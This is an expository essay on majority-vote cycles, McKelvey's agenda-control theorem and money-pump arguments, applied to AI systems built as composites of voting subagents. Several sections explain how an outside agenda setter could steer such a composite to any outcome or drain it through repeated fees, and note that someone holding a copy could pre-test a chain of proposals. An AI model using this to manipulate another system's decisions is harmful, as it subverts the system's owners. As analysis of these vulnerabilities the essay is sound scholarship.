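# Majority-vote cycles among subagents and the power of whoever sets the agenda

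## How consistent voters can produce a majority that goes in a circle

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when more than half of a group's members prefer option A to option B, more than half prefer B to C, and more than half prefer C to A. This can happen even when every member ranks the three options consistently. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described it in 1785, and it became one of the founding problems of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into a collective decision.

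Social choice theory developed around elections, juries and legislatures, but its voters need not be people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, scholars have applied one of its central results, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, to the conflicting criteria that a single decision maker has to weigh. The theory could similarly be applied to an artificial system whose parts favor different options.

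### Subagents and composites

A subagent is a part of a larger system and can be described as having its own preferences. A composite is a system that makes choices by combining the preferences of several subagents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) use these terms for neural networks in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define an outcome's value to the subagent as the logarithm of its probability. The outcome's value to the composite is a weighted sum of its values to the subagents.

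A composite that ranks outcomes by a sum cannot go in a circle, because the sum gives every outcome a single number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The composites at issue here count votes on one pair of outcomes at a time, so they can go in a circle. Most of the theory about them concerns committees of people. It applies to subagents only to the extent that they have stable rankings and settle matters by counting votes.

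Majority voting has a strong claim to be the fair method when there are only two options, but difficulties begin when there is a third. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when a voter changes sides.

### Three subagents and three options

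Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, sets out the usual assumptions. Each voter can rank all the options from best to worst, and the ranking is transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under the majority relation, one option beats another if more than half of the voters prefer it. If the number of voters is odd and none are indifferent or abstain, every pair has a winner.

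Take a composite of three subagents with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | A | B | C |
| Subagent 2 | B | C | A |
| Subagent 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is transitive. The votes on the three pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Votes for the first option | Votes for the second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Subagents 1 and 3 | Subagent 2 | A wins 2–1 |
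| B against C | Subagents 1 and 2 | Subagent 3 | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | Subagents 2 and 3 | Subagent 1 | C wins 2–1 |

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The majority relation is not transitive, although every subagent's ranking is. This seems a little less paradoxical because a different pair of subagents forms the majority at each vote. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, subagents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and subagents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Miller points out that a cycle always involves at least three distinct majorities with no member common to all of them. A subagent in every majority here would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no transitive ranking allows.

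*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on how to compare AI agents, uses the same rankings, with three equally weighted raters as the voters. Each rater scores every pair of alternatives +1 or −1, and the margin is the average of the three scores. Every link in the loop has a margin of one third, because two raters score it +1 and one scores it −1.

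The cycle can also arise with more than three voters. Schwartz observes in *Cycles and Social Choice* that any number of voters from three up, except four, can split into three factions that are each smaller than half. Any two factions then outvote the third, so the cycle returns if each faction takes a different ranking from the table. Four voters split at best into two, one and one, and the two single voters together make only half. The cycle can also occur with more than three options, because a block of options can take C's place.

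A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. It can still lose under a different voting method. Schwartz's example is the 1970 election for US Senator from New York. James Buckley won with the largest share of the vote but not a majority, while the Condorcet winner, by Schwartz's account, was the incumbent, Charles Goodell. The example of the three subagents has no Condorcet winner. Whatever the composite chooses, two of its three subagents prefer some other option and have the votes to switch to it.

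### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

To choose one of three options by pairwise votes, a group needs two rounds. The first round is between two of the options, and the second is between the winner and the third option. Legislatures in English-speaking countries generally handle amendments this way. A person or program, called the agenda setter, has to decide which options go to a vote and in what order.

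Suppose that the subagents vote sincerely, which means that each votes for the option it prefers in the pair at hand, without regard to later votes. The agenda setter has three possible orders to choose from:

| First round | Second round | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against C: C wins | C |
| B against C: B wins | B against A: A wins | A |
| C against A: C wins | C against B: B wins | B |

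Any option can win if it enters last. Only C beats A, so an agenda setter who wants A puts C against B in the first round, where C loses, and then brings in A to beat B. This is called steering, which means using the agenda to bring a group to the outcome the agenda setter wants. The agenda setter only needs to know the majority relation and control the order. This works when the subagents vote honestly, and the agenda setter doesn't need a vote, bribes or false information.

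If there were a Condorcet winner, it would win every contest no matter when it entered, so the order of the votes would not matter. The agenda setter could still keep it off the list, so Schwartz distinguishes several meanings of "agenda": the order of the votes, the set of options, and how separate questions are bundled or split. Cycles make the outcome sensitive to all of them.

Often one option, the status quo, is already in force and stays in force if a proposal fails. Suppose A is the status quo in the example. A proposal to replace A with B fails two to one, but a proposal to replace it with C passes two to one. The majority would then vote to replace C with B, and B with A, by two to one each time. After these three successful votes, the composite is back at A. If an outsider could charge a fee for each step, decision theorists would call the cycle a money pump.

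### Condorcet's sixty voters

Condorcet's first example of the cycle was less symmetrical than the version with three voters. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates the passage from his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. There are sixty voters. Twenty-three of them rank the candidates A, B, C. Of the nineteen who put B first, seventeen have C second and two have A second. Of the eighteen who put C first, ten have A second and eight have B second. The pairwise counts follow:

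- B beats C by 42 votes to 18.
- C beats A by 35 to 25.
- A beats B by 33 to 27.

The loop runs in the same direction as the one among the three subagents. Condorcet thought of each result as a proposition, such as "A is better than B". Three pairs with two possible results each make eight combinations. Six of these correspond to a ranking, and the other two, which he called contradictory, go in a circle.

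He still trusted pairwise voting after the discovery. He advised ranking the propositions by their support and discarding the weakest when they conflict. Here the weakest is that A is better than B, and without it B comes first, C second and A last. Barnett reports that scholars have found his instructions for larger numbers of candidates obscure. His remedy also cannot resolve the three-subagent example, because all the majorities there are the same size.

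His work on the subject was then forgotten. According to the political scientist Iain McLean, whom Barnett cites, scholars have had to discover voting theory four times because the first three discoveries were forgotten. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa made the first in the Middle Ages, Condorcet and his rival Jean-Charles de Borda the second, Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) the third, and Arrow the fourth, in the twentieth century.

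### Options on a line

In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the best-known case in which cycles cannot occur. Suppose the options lie on a line, as tax rates or school-leaving ages do. Each voter likes one position best, called the voter's ideal point, and likes other positions less the further they lie from it in either direction. Plotted along the line, the voter's preferences rise to one peak and then fall, so they are called single-peaked.

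Black showed that under these conditions the ideal point of the median voter, the one with as many ideal points to the left as to the right, is a Condorcet winner. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, lays out the proof step by step. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter prefers their own ideal point to any option on its left. So does everyone whose ideal point lies further right, because for them the option on the left is farther away in the same direction. Together they are a majority. The same argument, with left and right swapped, covers every option to the right. Black assumed sincere voting throughout, though Vlek also lists as a consequence of the theorem that no voter or group of voters could get a result they like better by voting insincerely.

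No ordering of the options along a line makes all three subagents' preferences single-peaked. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, since the peak is either in the middle or to one side of it. But in the example, subagent 1 ranks C last, subagent 2 ranks A last and subagent 3 ranks B last, so whichever option is in the middle, one subagent ranks it last.

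Changing subagent 3's ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A is enough to remove the cycle. Now no subagent puts B last, and the options fit on a line in the order A, B, C, with subagent 2 in the median position. B beats A with the votes of subagents 2 and 3, and it beats C with the votes of subagents 1 and 2. B wins under all three voting orders, so the agenda setter can't change the outcome by choosing the order.

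How reassuring this is depends on what the subagents disagree about. If they differed only in how much risk they would accept, their preferences might fit well on a single line. If one cared about speed, another about cost and another about safety, there would be no reason to expect that. As Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Black's conclusion does not hold in general once options differ in more than one dimension. Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem concerns how far an agenda setter can then lead the voters. Discussion before the vote may help by getting people to view an issue along a shared dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites surveys taken before and after group deliberation whose results are consistent with this, but adds that the question needs more empirical work.

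### Being right is a different matter

Condorcet's 1785 essay also contains his jury theorem, which is much more favourable to majority voting. It applies to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each voter has the same chance of judging correctly, better than one half but short of certainty, and the voters err independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 78 per cent of the time, and among eleven about 92 per cent.

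Much of the appeal of voting among AI systems comes from this kind of reasoning. Panels of language models often settle on an answer by majority vote, in the hope that the errors of individual models will cancel out. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes this as one of the most straightforward ways to combine their outputs. Even there, the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. Voters who copy one another add little, and if each is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

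None of this bears on cycles, because the jury theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is true. The three subagents disagree about what they want, and no fact about the world would show one of them to be mistaken. Adding voters strengthens the jury theorem's result but doesn't remove a cycle. Three million voters, split equally into three blocs with the subagents' preferences, produce the same cycle as the three subagents. A panel could therefore be excellent at answering factual questions and still have no stable choice among plans that its members value differently.

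Decision theorists have long regarded cyclic preferences in a single agent as a weakness that others can exploit. There are three views on whether a system of consistent subagents that decides by majority has the same weakness. The first is that it does, because whoever controls the agenda can lead it to the outcomes they want or charge it for going around the cycle. The second is that the danger is real but bounded, because the voters' preferences and the voting rules limit what an agenda setter can do. The third is that the subagents would notice their losses from the cycle and agree to stop it.

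## The case that an agenda setter can reach any outcome

In the example of the three subagents, the agenda setter could choose among three outcomes, each of them some subagent's favorite, but a cycle can include many more options. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey published a theorem showing that if options can vary in more than one respect, a cycle usually runs through all of them. His result contradicted the economist Gordon Tullock, who had argued in 1967 that voting cycles posed little problem for democracy because they would generally stay within a small region of the possible policies. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, Tullock relied on an illustration instead of a systematic proof, and his article prompted McKelvey to examine the question.

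### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated options as points in a space of two or more dimensions. Each dimension is a feature on which options can differ, such as spending on schools or spending on roads. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options lies nearer to it.
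- The group votes on two options at a time by simple majority, and everyone votes sincerely.
- No option is unbeaten. In other words, for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

McKelvey showed that for any two points X and Y, a finite chain of options leads from X to Y, in which each option beats the one before it. Another chain leads from Y back to X, so any two points belong to a common majority cycle.

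An agenda setter who knows the chain can propose its options one after another, and each will pass. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that he can therefore move the group from any status quo to his own ideal point, however extreme that is compared with the voters' ideal points. He can even move the group to a Pareto-dominated outcome, meaning that another option would be better for at least one member and worse for none.

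### Median lines and reflections

In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his colleague, Palfrey notes that McKelvey's proof that the chain exists is constructive and contains a recipe that an agenda setter could follow. Feld and colleagues explain the geometry for an odd number of voters in two dimensions.

The perpendicular bisector of the line segment between the status quo and a proposal is the line that crosses the segment's midpoint at a right angle. Voters whose ideal points lie on the proposal's side of the bisector are nearer to the proposal and vote for it, while voters on the other side vote against it. The agenda setter therefore needs a proposal whose bisector leaves more than half of the ideal points on the proposal's side.

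An agenda setter can use a median line to find a proposal that beats the status quo. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one median line in each direction, and it passes through at least one ideal point. Suppose the status quo lies off a median line. Its mirror image is directly across the line at the same distance, so the median line is the bisector between the two points. If the agenda setter proposes a point just short of the mirror image, the bisector shifts slightly toward the status quo. Every voter on the median line or beyond it is then closer to the proposal than to the status quo. Fewer than half of the voters are on the status quo's side of the median line, so the proposal wins.

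Any point between the status quo and its mirror image beats the status quo for the same reason. Points near the mirror image move the group furthest, but voters on the median line gain almost nothing from them.

In Duncan Black's model, the options lie on a line with a single median point, and a group that reaches that point stays there. In two dimensions, each direction has its own median line. These lines usually do not all cross at one point, so a status quo on one of them is off others, and the agenda setter can move it again.

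### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

In one example, three subagents have ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), and the status quo is (3, 2), near the middle of the triangle they form. Each side of the triangle is a median line, since two ideal points lie on it and the third lies to one side.

The agenda setter first uses the bottom side, which joins subagents 1 and 2. The mirror image of (3, 2) across it is (3, −2), so the agenda setter proposes a point just short of that, (3, −1.9). The next proposal uses the side that joins subagents 2 and 3. The mirror image of (3, −1.9) across that side is about (9.09, 1.75), so the agenda setter proposes (9, 1.7). The last proposal uses the side that joins subagents 1 and 3. The mirror image of (9, 1.7) across that side is about (−2.74, 8.74), so the agenda setter proposes (−2.6, 8.6).

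Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances. Subagent 1, for instance, is √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.61 away from the status quo.

| Option | Distance from subagent 1 | Distance from subagent 2 | Distance from subagent 3 | Votes for replacing the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 | Status quo |
| (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 6.90 | Subagents 1 and 2 |
| (9, 1.7) | 9.16 | 3.45 | 6.85 | Subagents 2 and 3 |
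| (−2.6, 8.6) | 8.98 | 12.16 | 6.66 | Subagents 1 and 3 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three subagents like the last option less than the first. The distance from the option grows from 3.61 to 8.98 for subagent 1, from 3.61 to 12.16 for subagent 2, and from 3.00 to 6.66 for subagent 3.

No subagent made a mistake in any single vote. In each round, the two subagents in the majority gained less than 0.2 each, while the one in the minority lost far more. The losses were 3.9 in the first round, 5.6 in the second and 8.7 in the third. Each subagent was in the minority once, and that loss was larger than its two gains combined. If the agenda setter now proposed a return to (3, 2), all three would vote for it, and the cycle would close.

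### From one step to any destination

An agenda setter would rarely want to make everyone worse off for its own sake, but a bad outcome can help it reach the outcome it wants. Suppose it wants (7, 3), which is 7.62 from subagent 1, 3.16 from subagent 2 and 4.47 from subagent 3. In a direct vote against (3, 2), (7, 3) loses two to one, because only subagent 2 is nearer to it. After the three votes in the table, (7, 3) instead faces (−2.6, 8.6) and wins unanimously. It wins even though it lies outside the triangle, and for any point outside the triangle there is a point on the edge that all three subagents prefer.

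The general proof uses the same strategy. The agenda setter leads the group so far out that a majority prefers the target, and then proposes the target. To show that this always works, Feld and colleagues take the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If no point is unbeaten, the circle has a positive radius, and at least three median lines touch it without crossing it. Wherever the status quo is, it lies on the same side of at least one of those three lines as the center of the circle. The mirror image of the status quo across that line is farther from the center than the status quo is.

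If the agenda setter picks the best of the lines that touch the circle, a full reflection adds at least 4*r*² to the squared distance from the center, where *r* is the circle's radius. A proposal just short of the mirror image adds almost as much, so repeated steps can take the group as far out as the agenda setter likes. Coming back in is easy, because a point beats the status quo whenever it is closer to the center by more than the circle's diameter.

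In the worked example, the circle fits exactly inside the triangle, with its center at about (3, 1.7) and a radius of about 1.7. The four options in the table lie 0.3, 3.6, 6.0 and 8.9 from the center. After the third vote, the agenda setter can reach any point within 5.4 of the center with one more proposal, which covers the whole triangle and a wide margin around it. Targets farther away take more votes, and McKelvey's theorem guarantees only that this number is finite.

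### Why an unbeaten point is so rare

All this assumes that every point can be beaten. A point that lies off some median line loses to a proposal on the other side of that line. A point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it.

With an odd number of voters, a point that lies on every median line must be a voter's ideal point. There are infinitely many median lines, one for each direction, and each passes through an ideal point. If a point is nobody's ideal, only finitely many lines through it also pass through an ideal point, so it cannot lie on every median line.

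The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how the remaining voters must be placed. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari 1997) describes the construction. One voter is at the center, and the others are in pairs, with the two members of each pair on opposite sides of the center along a straight line through it. They need not be equally far from the center. A proposal to leave the center cannot bring the outcome nearer to both members of a pair, so at least one member of each pair votes against it. The voter at the center also votes against it, which makes a majority.

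For example, five voters might have ideal points at (0, 0), (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). Here (0, 0) is unbeaten. Now move the voter at (4, 0) to (4, 1). A proposal of (−0.1, 0.6) then beats (0, 0) by three votes to two:

- The voter at (−4, 0) is now 3.95 from the outcome instead of 4.
- The voter at (0, 4) is 3.40 away instead of 4.
- The voter at (4, 1) is 4.119 away instead of 4.123.

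No other point becomes unbeaten. The other four ideal points are at the corners of the group, so each has all the other voters on one side and none on the opposite side to balance them.

With the original five voters, an agenda setter could only have moved the outcome closer to the unbeaten point. Feld and colleagues show that, when such a point exists, one option beats another exactly when it is closer to that point. After one voter shifts, a chain of majority votes can lead to any outcome. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* similarly describes a cycle that covers the whole space as soon as Plott's symmetry fails even slightly.

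People's ideal points would hardly ever line up this precisely. If they were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact pairing would be zero. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) state in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that, among all possible combinations of options and majority preferences, those with an option that beats all others form a set of measure zero.

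Even numbers of voters are partly an exception. In Saari's example, four voters sit at the corners of a four-sided figure. The point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, because any move away from it takes the outcome farther from at least one end of each diagonal, and two opponents out of four are enough to block a change. If a voter moves slightly, the diagonals still cross, so there is still an unbeaten point close to the old one. This doesn't carry over to three dimensions, where two lines generally don't meet.

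When a group has an even number of voters, an unbeaten option may not limit the agenda setter if the group starts somewhere else. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example, taken from earlier work by Ferejohn, Fiorina and Packel, with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle in which each beats the next by three votes to one. The fifth ties two to two with each of the others, so it neither beats nor loses to any of them. The group stays at the fifth option if it starts there, but if it starts at one of the other four, an agenda setter can take it around the cycle indefinitely.

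### Other kinds of preferences

Few real preferences depend only on the distance from an ideal point. A voter may care far more about one feature than another, or may want more of one feature only when there is also more of the other. Plott's condition has a version for such cases, based on each voter's gradient, the direction in which a small change in the outcome would please the voter most. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends this version to populations large enough to treat as a continuous distribution. A point is then unbeaten only if, for any range of directions, the voters whose gradients lie within it are exactly balanced by those whose gradients lie in the opposite range.

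*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) also removes the distance assumption from the cycling theorem itself and replaces it with two fairly weak conditions. Each voter's preferences must be continuous, so that a small enough change in the outcome makes only a small difference to the voter, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. Virtually all points then generally belong to the same cycle. Exceptions occur only when the boundary of the set of cycling points meets conditions that McKelvey calls extremely restrictive. He concluded that an agenda setter can generally design a series of pairwise votes that ends at almost any point, including Pareto-dominated ones.

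McKelvey showed in 1979 that similar results hold beyond simple majority voting, for any rule under which exactly one camp has the power to decide however the voters split into two. Weighted voting is such a rule if ties are impossible. Giving some subagents more votes would therefore not be enough to prevent cycles unless one of them had more than half the votes. That subagent's ideal point would then be unbeaten, but the composite would no longer be deciding by majority in any useful sense.

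Norman Schofield published another version in 1978, for preferences that smooth utility functions can represent. McKelvey's chains may jump from one end of the space to the other. Cohen and Matthews, in *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets*, contrast these jumps with Schofield's local and continuous cycling, in which the outcome moves along an unbroken path and a majority favors going further at every point. Both approaches led to the conclusion that cycles tend to cover a large part of the space.

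Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that for almost all smooth preferences, there is no unbeaten point in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even. Guaranteeing that majority votes connect any two points in the whole space takes more dimensions: four for an odd number of voters and five for an even number. McKelvey's chains need fewer dimensions because they can jump between distant points.

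In *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, Banks (1995) found errors in the proofs Schofield and McKelvey had used to establish the number of dimensions at which unbeaten points almost always disappear, and he worked out the right dimensions for their method. Saari considered the error serious enough to reopen the problem and derived exact limits by a different method. For simple majority voting, his limits agree with Schofield's thresholds of two and three dimensions. The reflection argument doesn't depend on the faulty proofs.

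### What the agenda setter needs

An agenda setter who knows that a chain exists may still be unable to use it. Feld and colleagues list several conditions that the agenda setter's power depends on, and note that McKelvey recognized most of them in 1976 but did not explore them.

The agenda setter has to know every voter's preferences, and know them accurately to make proposals close to the mirror images. Suppose subagent 3's ideal point in the worked example is actually (2.9, 5), a tenth of a unit to the left of where the agenda setter believes it is. The first proposal still passes, but the second, (9, 1.7), fails because it is 6.94 from subagent 3's ideal point and the option it would replace is only 6.90 away. The agenda setter could allow for such errors by stopping farther short of each mirror image, but each vote would then move the group less.

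The agenda setter also needs voters to act on very small differences. If each of the three subagents voted for the status quo unless a proposal was at least 0.2 nearer to its ideal point, all three proposals in the table would fail. The agenda setter could try proposals closer to the median lines, where the winning side gains more, but these would not take the group as far out.

The agenda setter also needs voters to vote sincerely, and she can encourage this by revealing only one proposal at a time. Feld and colleagues argue that voters then have no real alternative, because they can't take later votes into account without knowing what they will be. Voters who see the whole agenda in advance and know one another's preferences can vote with the final outcome in mind. That may protect them, although *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) finds that an agenda setter who can choose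 proposals during the voting still gets the outcome she wants when there are three or more dimensions.

The rules must also let the agenda setter start with the status quo and make as many proposals as the chain requires, each as far from the last as necessary. If the status quo entered the voting last, as parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries normally requires, the final winner would have to beat it directly. In the example, neither (−2.6, 8.6) nor (7, 3) could do that.

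### Subagents that weigh several features

Applying McKelvey's theorem to a composite extends his work. A composite might, for example, compare project plans by cost, completion time and risk. Each plan is then a point in three-dimensional space, and each subagent has an ideal point, the combination of the three features it likes best. Suppose the number of subagents is odd, their preferences are stable, and the composite adopts a new plan whenever a majority prefers it to the current one. Unless the ideal points satisfy Plott's symmetry condition, anyone who can submit plans without restriction can lead the composite from any plan to any other.

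The final plan may be one that every subagent considers worse than the original. Their agreement doesn't protect them, because the agenda setter never has to hold a vote between the two.

Subagents can be vulnerable even if they have no ideal combination of features. Suppose subagent 1 cares only about speed, subagent 2 only about saving money and subagent 3 only about safety, and each always prefers a higher score. The current plan scores 10 on all three.

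| Plan | Speed | Savings | Safety | Votes for replacing the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| First proposal | 11 | 11 | 4 | Subagents 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 12 | 5 | 5 | Subagents 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 6 | 6 | 6 | Subagents 2 and 3 |

Three majority votes have moved the composite from 10 to 6 on every feature. As in the geometric example, the agenda setter wins two votes in each round by offering those subagents small gains, and leaves the third worse off. These preferences meet the conditions of McKelvey's 1979 theorem because they are continuous and no two subagents want the same changes.

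Software might meet some of the agenda setter's requirements more easily than a committee would. A subagent that scores two plans and votes for the higher-scoring one always votes sincerely, even when the scores differ only in the last decimal place. An outsider with a copy of the composite could test proposals on it and find a chain that works before submitting anything to the original. An automated system might also quickly finish a series of votes that would exhaust a legislature.

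The theorem may not carry over so well in other respects. It assumes a continuous range of options, and a composite that chooses from five fixed plans may have none near the mirror image of the current one. The agenda setter could then reach only the plans that a chain of majorities connects to the current one. Features also have natural limits, such as a cost that can't fall below zero, and these may rule out some of the extreme plans used as intermediate steps. If the number of subagents is even and they disagree about only two features, there may be an unbeaten plan that stays unbeaten when their preferences change slightly.

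Subagents could also be exact copies of one another. If more than half of them share an ideal point, no proposal can beat it. Saari dismisses complete agreement among human voters as too unlikely to matter, but a developer could easily produce it by building several subagents from one model. If different instructions gave the copies even slightly different ideal points, though, the unbeaten point would usually disappear and the theorem would apply again. With ideal points so close together, the agenda setter might still need a very long series of votes to move the outcome far from them.

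## The case that a cycling majority can be drained of money

When majority votes cycle, an agenda setter who collects a fee for each change may not care which option the group ends up with. Decision theorists first studied money pumps as a danger to a single person with cyclic preferences.

### Mr. S and the department head

The original example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A university can give Mr. S one of three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with reasons that make these preferences less strange. Mr. S would accept slightly less pay to move up one rank, but he would give up the top rank for a much higher salary.

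*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes what happens next. The department head offers Mr. S the associate professorship instead of the assistant professorship "for a small consideration", and Mr. S pays $25. He pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then remembers that Mr. S would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too. If Mr. S pays a third time, he will have spent $75 to get the post he started with, and the department head can repeat the same offers.

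Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. He reads Davidson and his colleagues as arguing that Mr. S would regret whichever post he chose, and doubts that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, splits the usual argument into two claims. The first is that an exploiter can get an agent with cyclic preferences to pay for a series of exchanges that ends where it began. The second is that this vulnerability proves the preferences irrational. Philosophers have disputed both, and someone can accept the first without accepting the second. The first matters more to the owner of a composite, who loses the money whether or not the preferences are irrational.

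The argument also assumes that someone who prefers one option to another prefers it by enough to pay some small fee for it. Otherwise, the agent could avoid losing money by never being willing to pay for anything.

### A round trip for three subagents

A money pump works the same way wherever the cyclic preferences come from. Gustafsson mentions majority rule as one source. A dedicated democrat who prefers whatever most people prefer will have cyclic preferences whenever the majority does. The same is true of a composite that adopts whatever most of its subagents prefer.

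Take the three subagents with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose that a subagent's first choice is worth 2 to it, its second choice 1 and its third choice 0, all in units of money. The composite holds A. The agenda setter offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, and charges a fee *f* for each trade, which the subagents share equally. Before the fee, the trades have these effects:

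| Trade | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | −2 | +1 | +1 | Subagents 2 and 3 |
| C for B | +1 | +1 | −2 | Subagents 1 and 2 |
| B for A | +1 | −2 | +1 | Subagents 1 and 3 |
| Whole round trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Each trade gives two subagents 1 and takes 2 from the third. The two that gain will vote for the trade as long as their share of the fee, *f*/3, is less than 1, so a majority will accept any fee below 3. After three trades, the composite has A again, and each subagent has paid *f*/3 three times, so each is worse off by *f*.

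At a fee of 0.3, each subagent pays 0.1 per trade and 0.3 per round trip. Ten round trips cost each of them 3, which is more than the gap of 2 between its best and worst options. Every subagent would have done better if the composite had switched to that subagent's least favorite option at the start, without a fee, and stayed there. Yet each of the thirty trades passed two to one, and each subagent that voted for a trade gained 0.9 from it.

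The agenda setter could also charge a higher fee. At 2.7, each subagent in the majority pays 0.9 for a gain of 1, so the trade still passes. One round trip then costs each subagent 2.7.

The gains and losses in each trade add up to zero, so the fee is a net loss to the group. The vote doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only how many subagents gain, not how much the other one loses. If the composite added up the values instead, all three options would total 3, and it wouldn't pay to switch between them.

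The agenda setter can drain the subagents even if they don't split the fee equally. If only the subagents who voted for a trade paid for it, each would pay *f*/2, and the agenda setter could charge anything below 2. If the majority could make the outvoted subagent pay the whole fee, the fee would have no upper limit. In both cases, each subagent loses *f* per round trip, because each is in the majority twice and outvoted once.

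Larger majorities don't necessarily prevent the loss. Rabinowicz describes a cycle among a hundred options that a person compares in a hundred respects. Each option is better than the one before it in ninety-nine of them. If the respects are subagents instead, every trade passes by ninety-nine votes to one. Ninety-nine subagents get an option one place higher in their rankings, and the remaining one goes from its first choice to its last. If each place in a ranking is worth one unit of money and the subagents split the fee equally, the agenda setter could charge almost 100 units per trade.

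A group may be drained of money even without voting. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, a husband and wife share assets, and either can trade them without the other's consent. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while the husband prefers *z* to *y*. An exploiter trades *y* to the wife for *x*, then *z* to the husband for *y*, then *x* to the wife for *z*. The couple have paid for three trades and are back at *x*, though neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz does not find this mysterious, since people who share assets but make decisions separately can lose money together even when each acts rationally and knows what is happening.

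### Money pumps and steering

A money pump leaves every member of the group worse off, whereas steering can leave some of them better off. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list the two as separate penalties of cyclic choice, along with the lack of a best option.

Suppose the composite holds A and the agenda setter wants B. B would lose a direct vote against A, so the agenda setter offers C first, then B, and charges nothing. Subagents 1 and 3 each lose 1, and subagent 2 gains 2. Subagent 2 has no reason to complain and might gladly have paid the agenda setter for this outcome. After a round trip with fees, by contrast, no subagent would defend the result.

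Both harms require the subagents to vote sincerely, but they differ in what else they require:

| Condition | Money pump | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A common budget | Needed, unless the agenda setter can collect from the subagents separately | Not needed |
| Divisible fees | Needed, because the winners must gain more than they pay | Not needed |
| Repeated offers | Needed, because the option that the composite gave up has to come back | Only as many offers as it takes to reach the target |
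| No memory of earlier holdings | Needed, because a composite with a record could refuse to buy back what it once had | Not needed |

A composite could protect itself from repeated round trips by never reconsidering an option it has voted to replace. Starting from A, it would accept C and then B but refuse to return to A, so the agenda setter could collect at most two fees. But as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out, an agenda setter can still steer a group that follows this kind of rule by choosing the order of the votes.

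The exploiter's need for divisible fees gives the agent less protection. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* notes that an agent might prefer A to B by so little that no available payment is small enough. An exploiter could ask for a tiny chance of a payment instead, but the post replies that a chance that small may be physically impossible to produce. It concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the options. An agent can therefore escape this way only when hardly anything is at stake. In the three-subagent example, the smallest possible payment would have to be at least 3 to block every trade.

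Steering the agenda and draining money can both leave every subagent worse off. McKelvey's result shows that an agenda can end at a Pareto-dominated point even when no one pays a fee. A money pump also produces a dominated outcome, because every subagent would rather have A and its money than A without it.

### An agent that sees the pump coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the pump works only on people who don't look ahead, since an agent who realizes where the trades are leading can refuse them. An exploiter who knows more than the victim can take advantage of anyone, however sensible their preferences. So to show that the preferences are at fault, the argument has to work on an agent who knows in advance which offers are coming.

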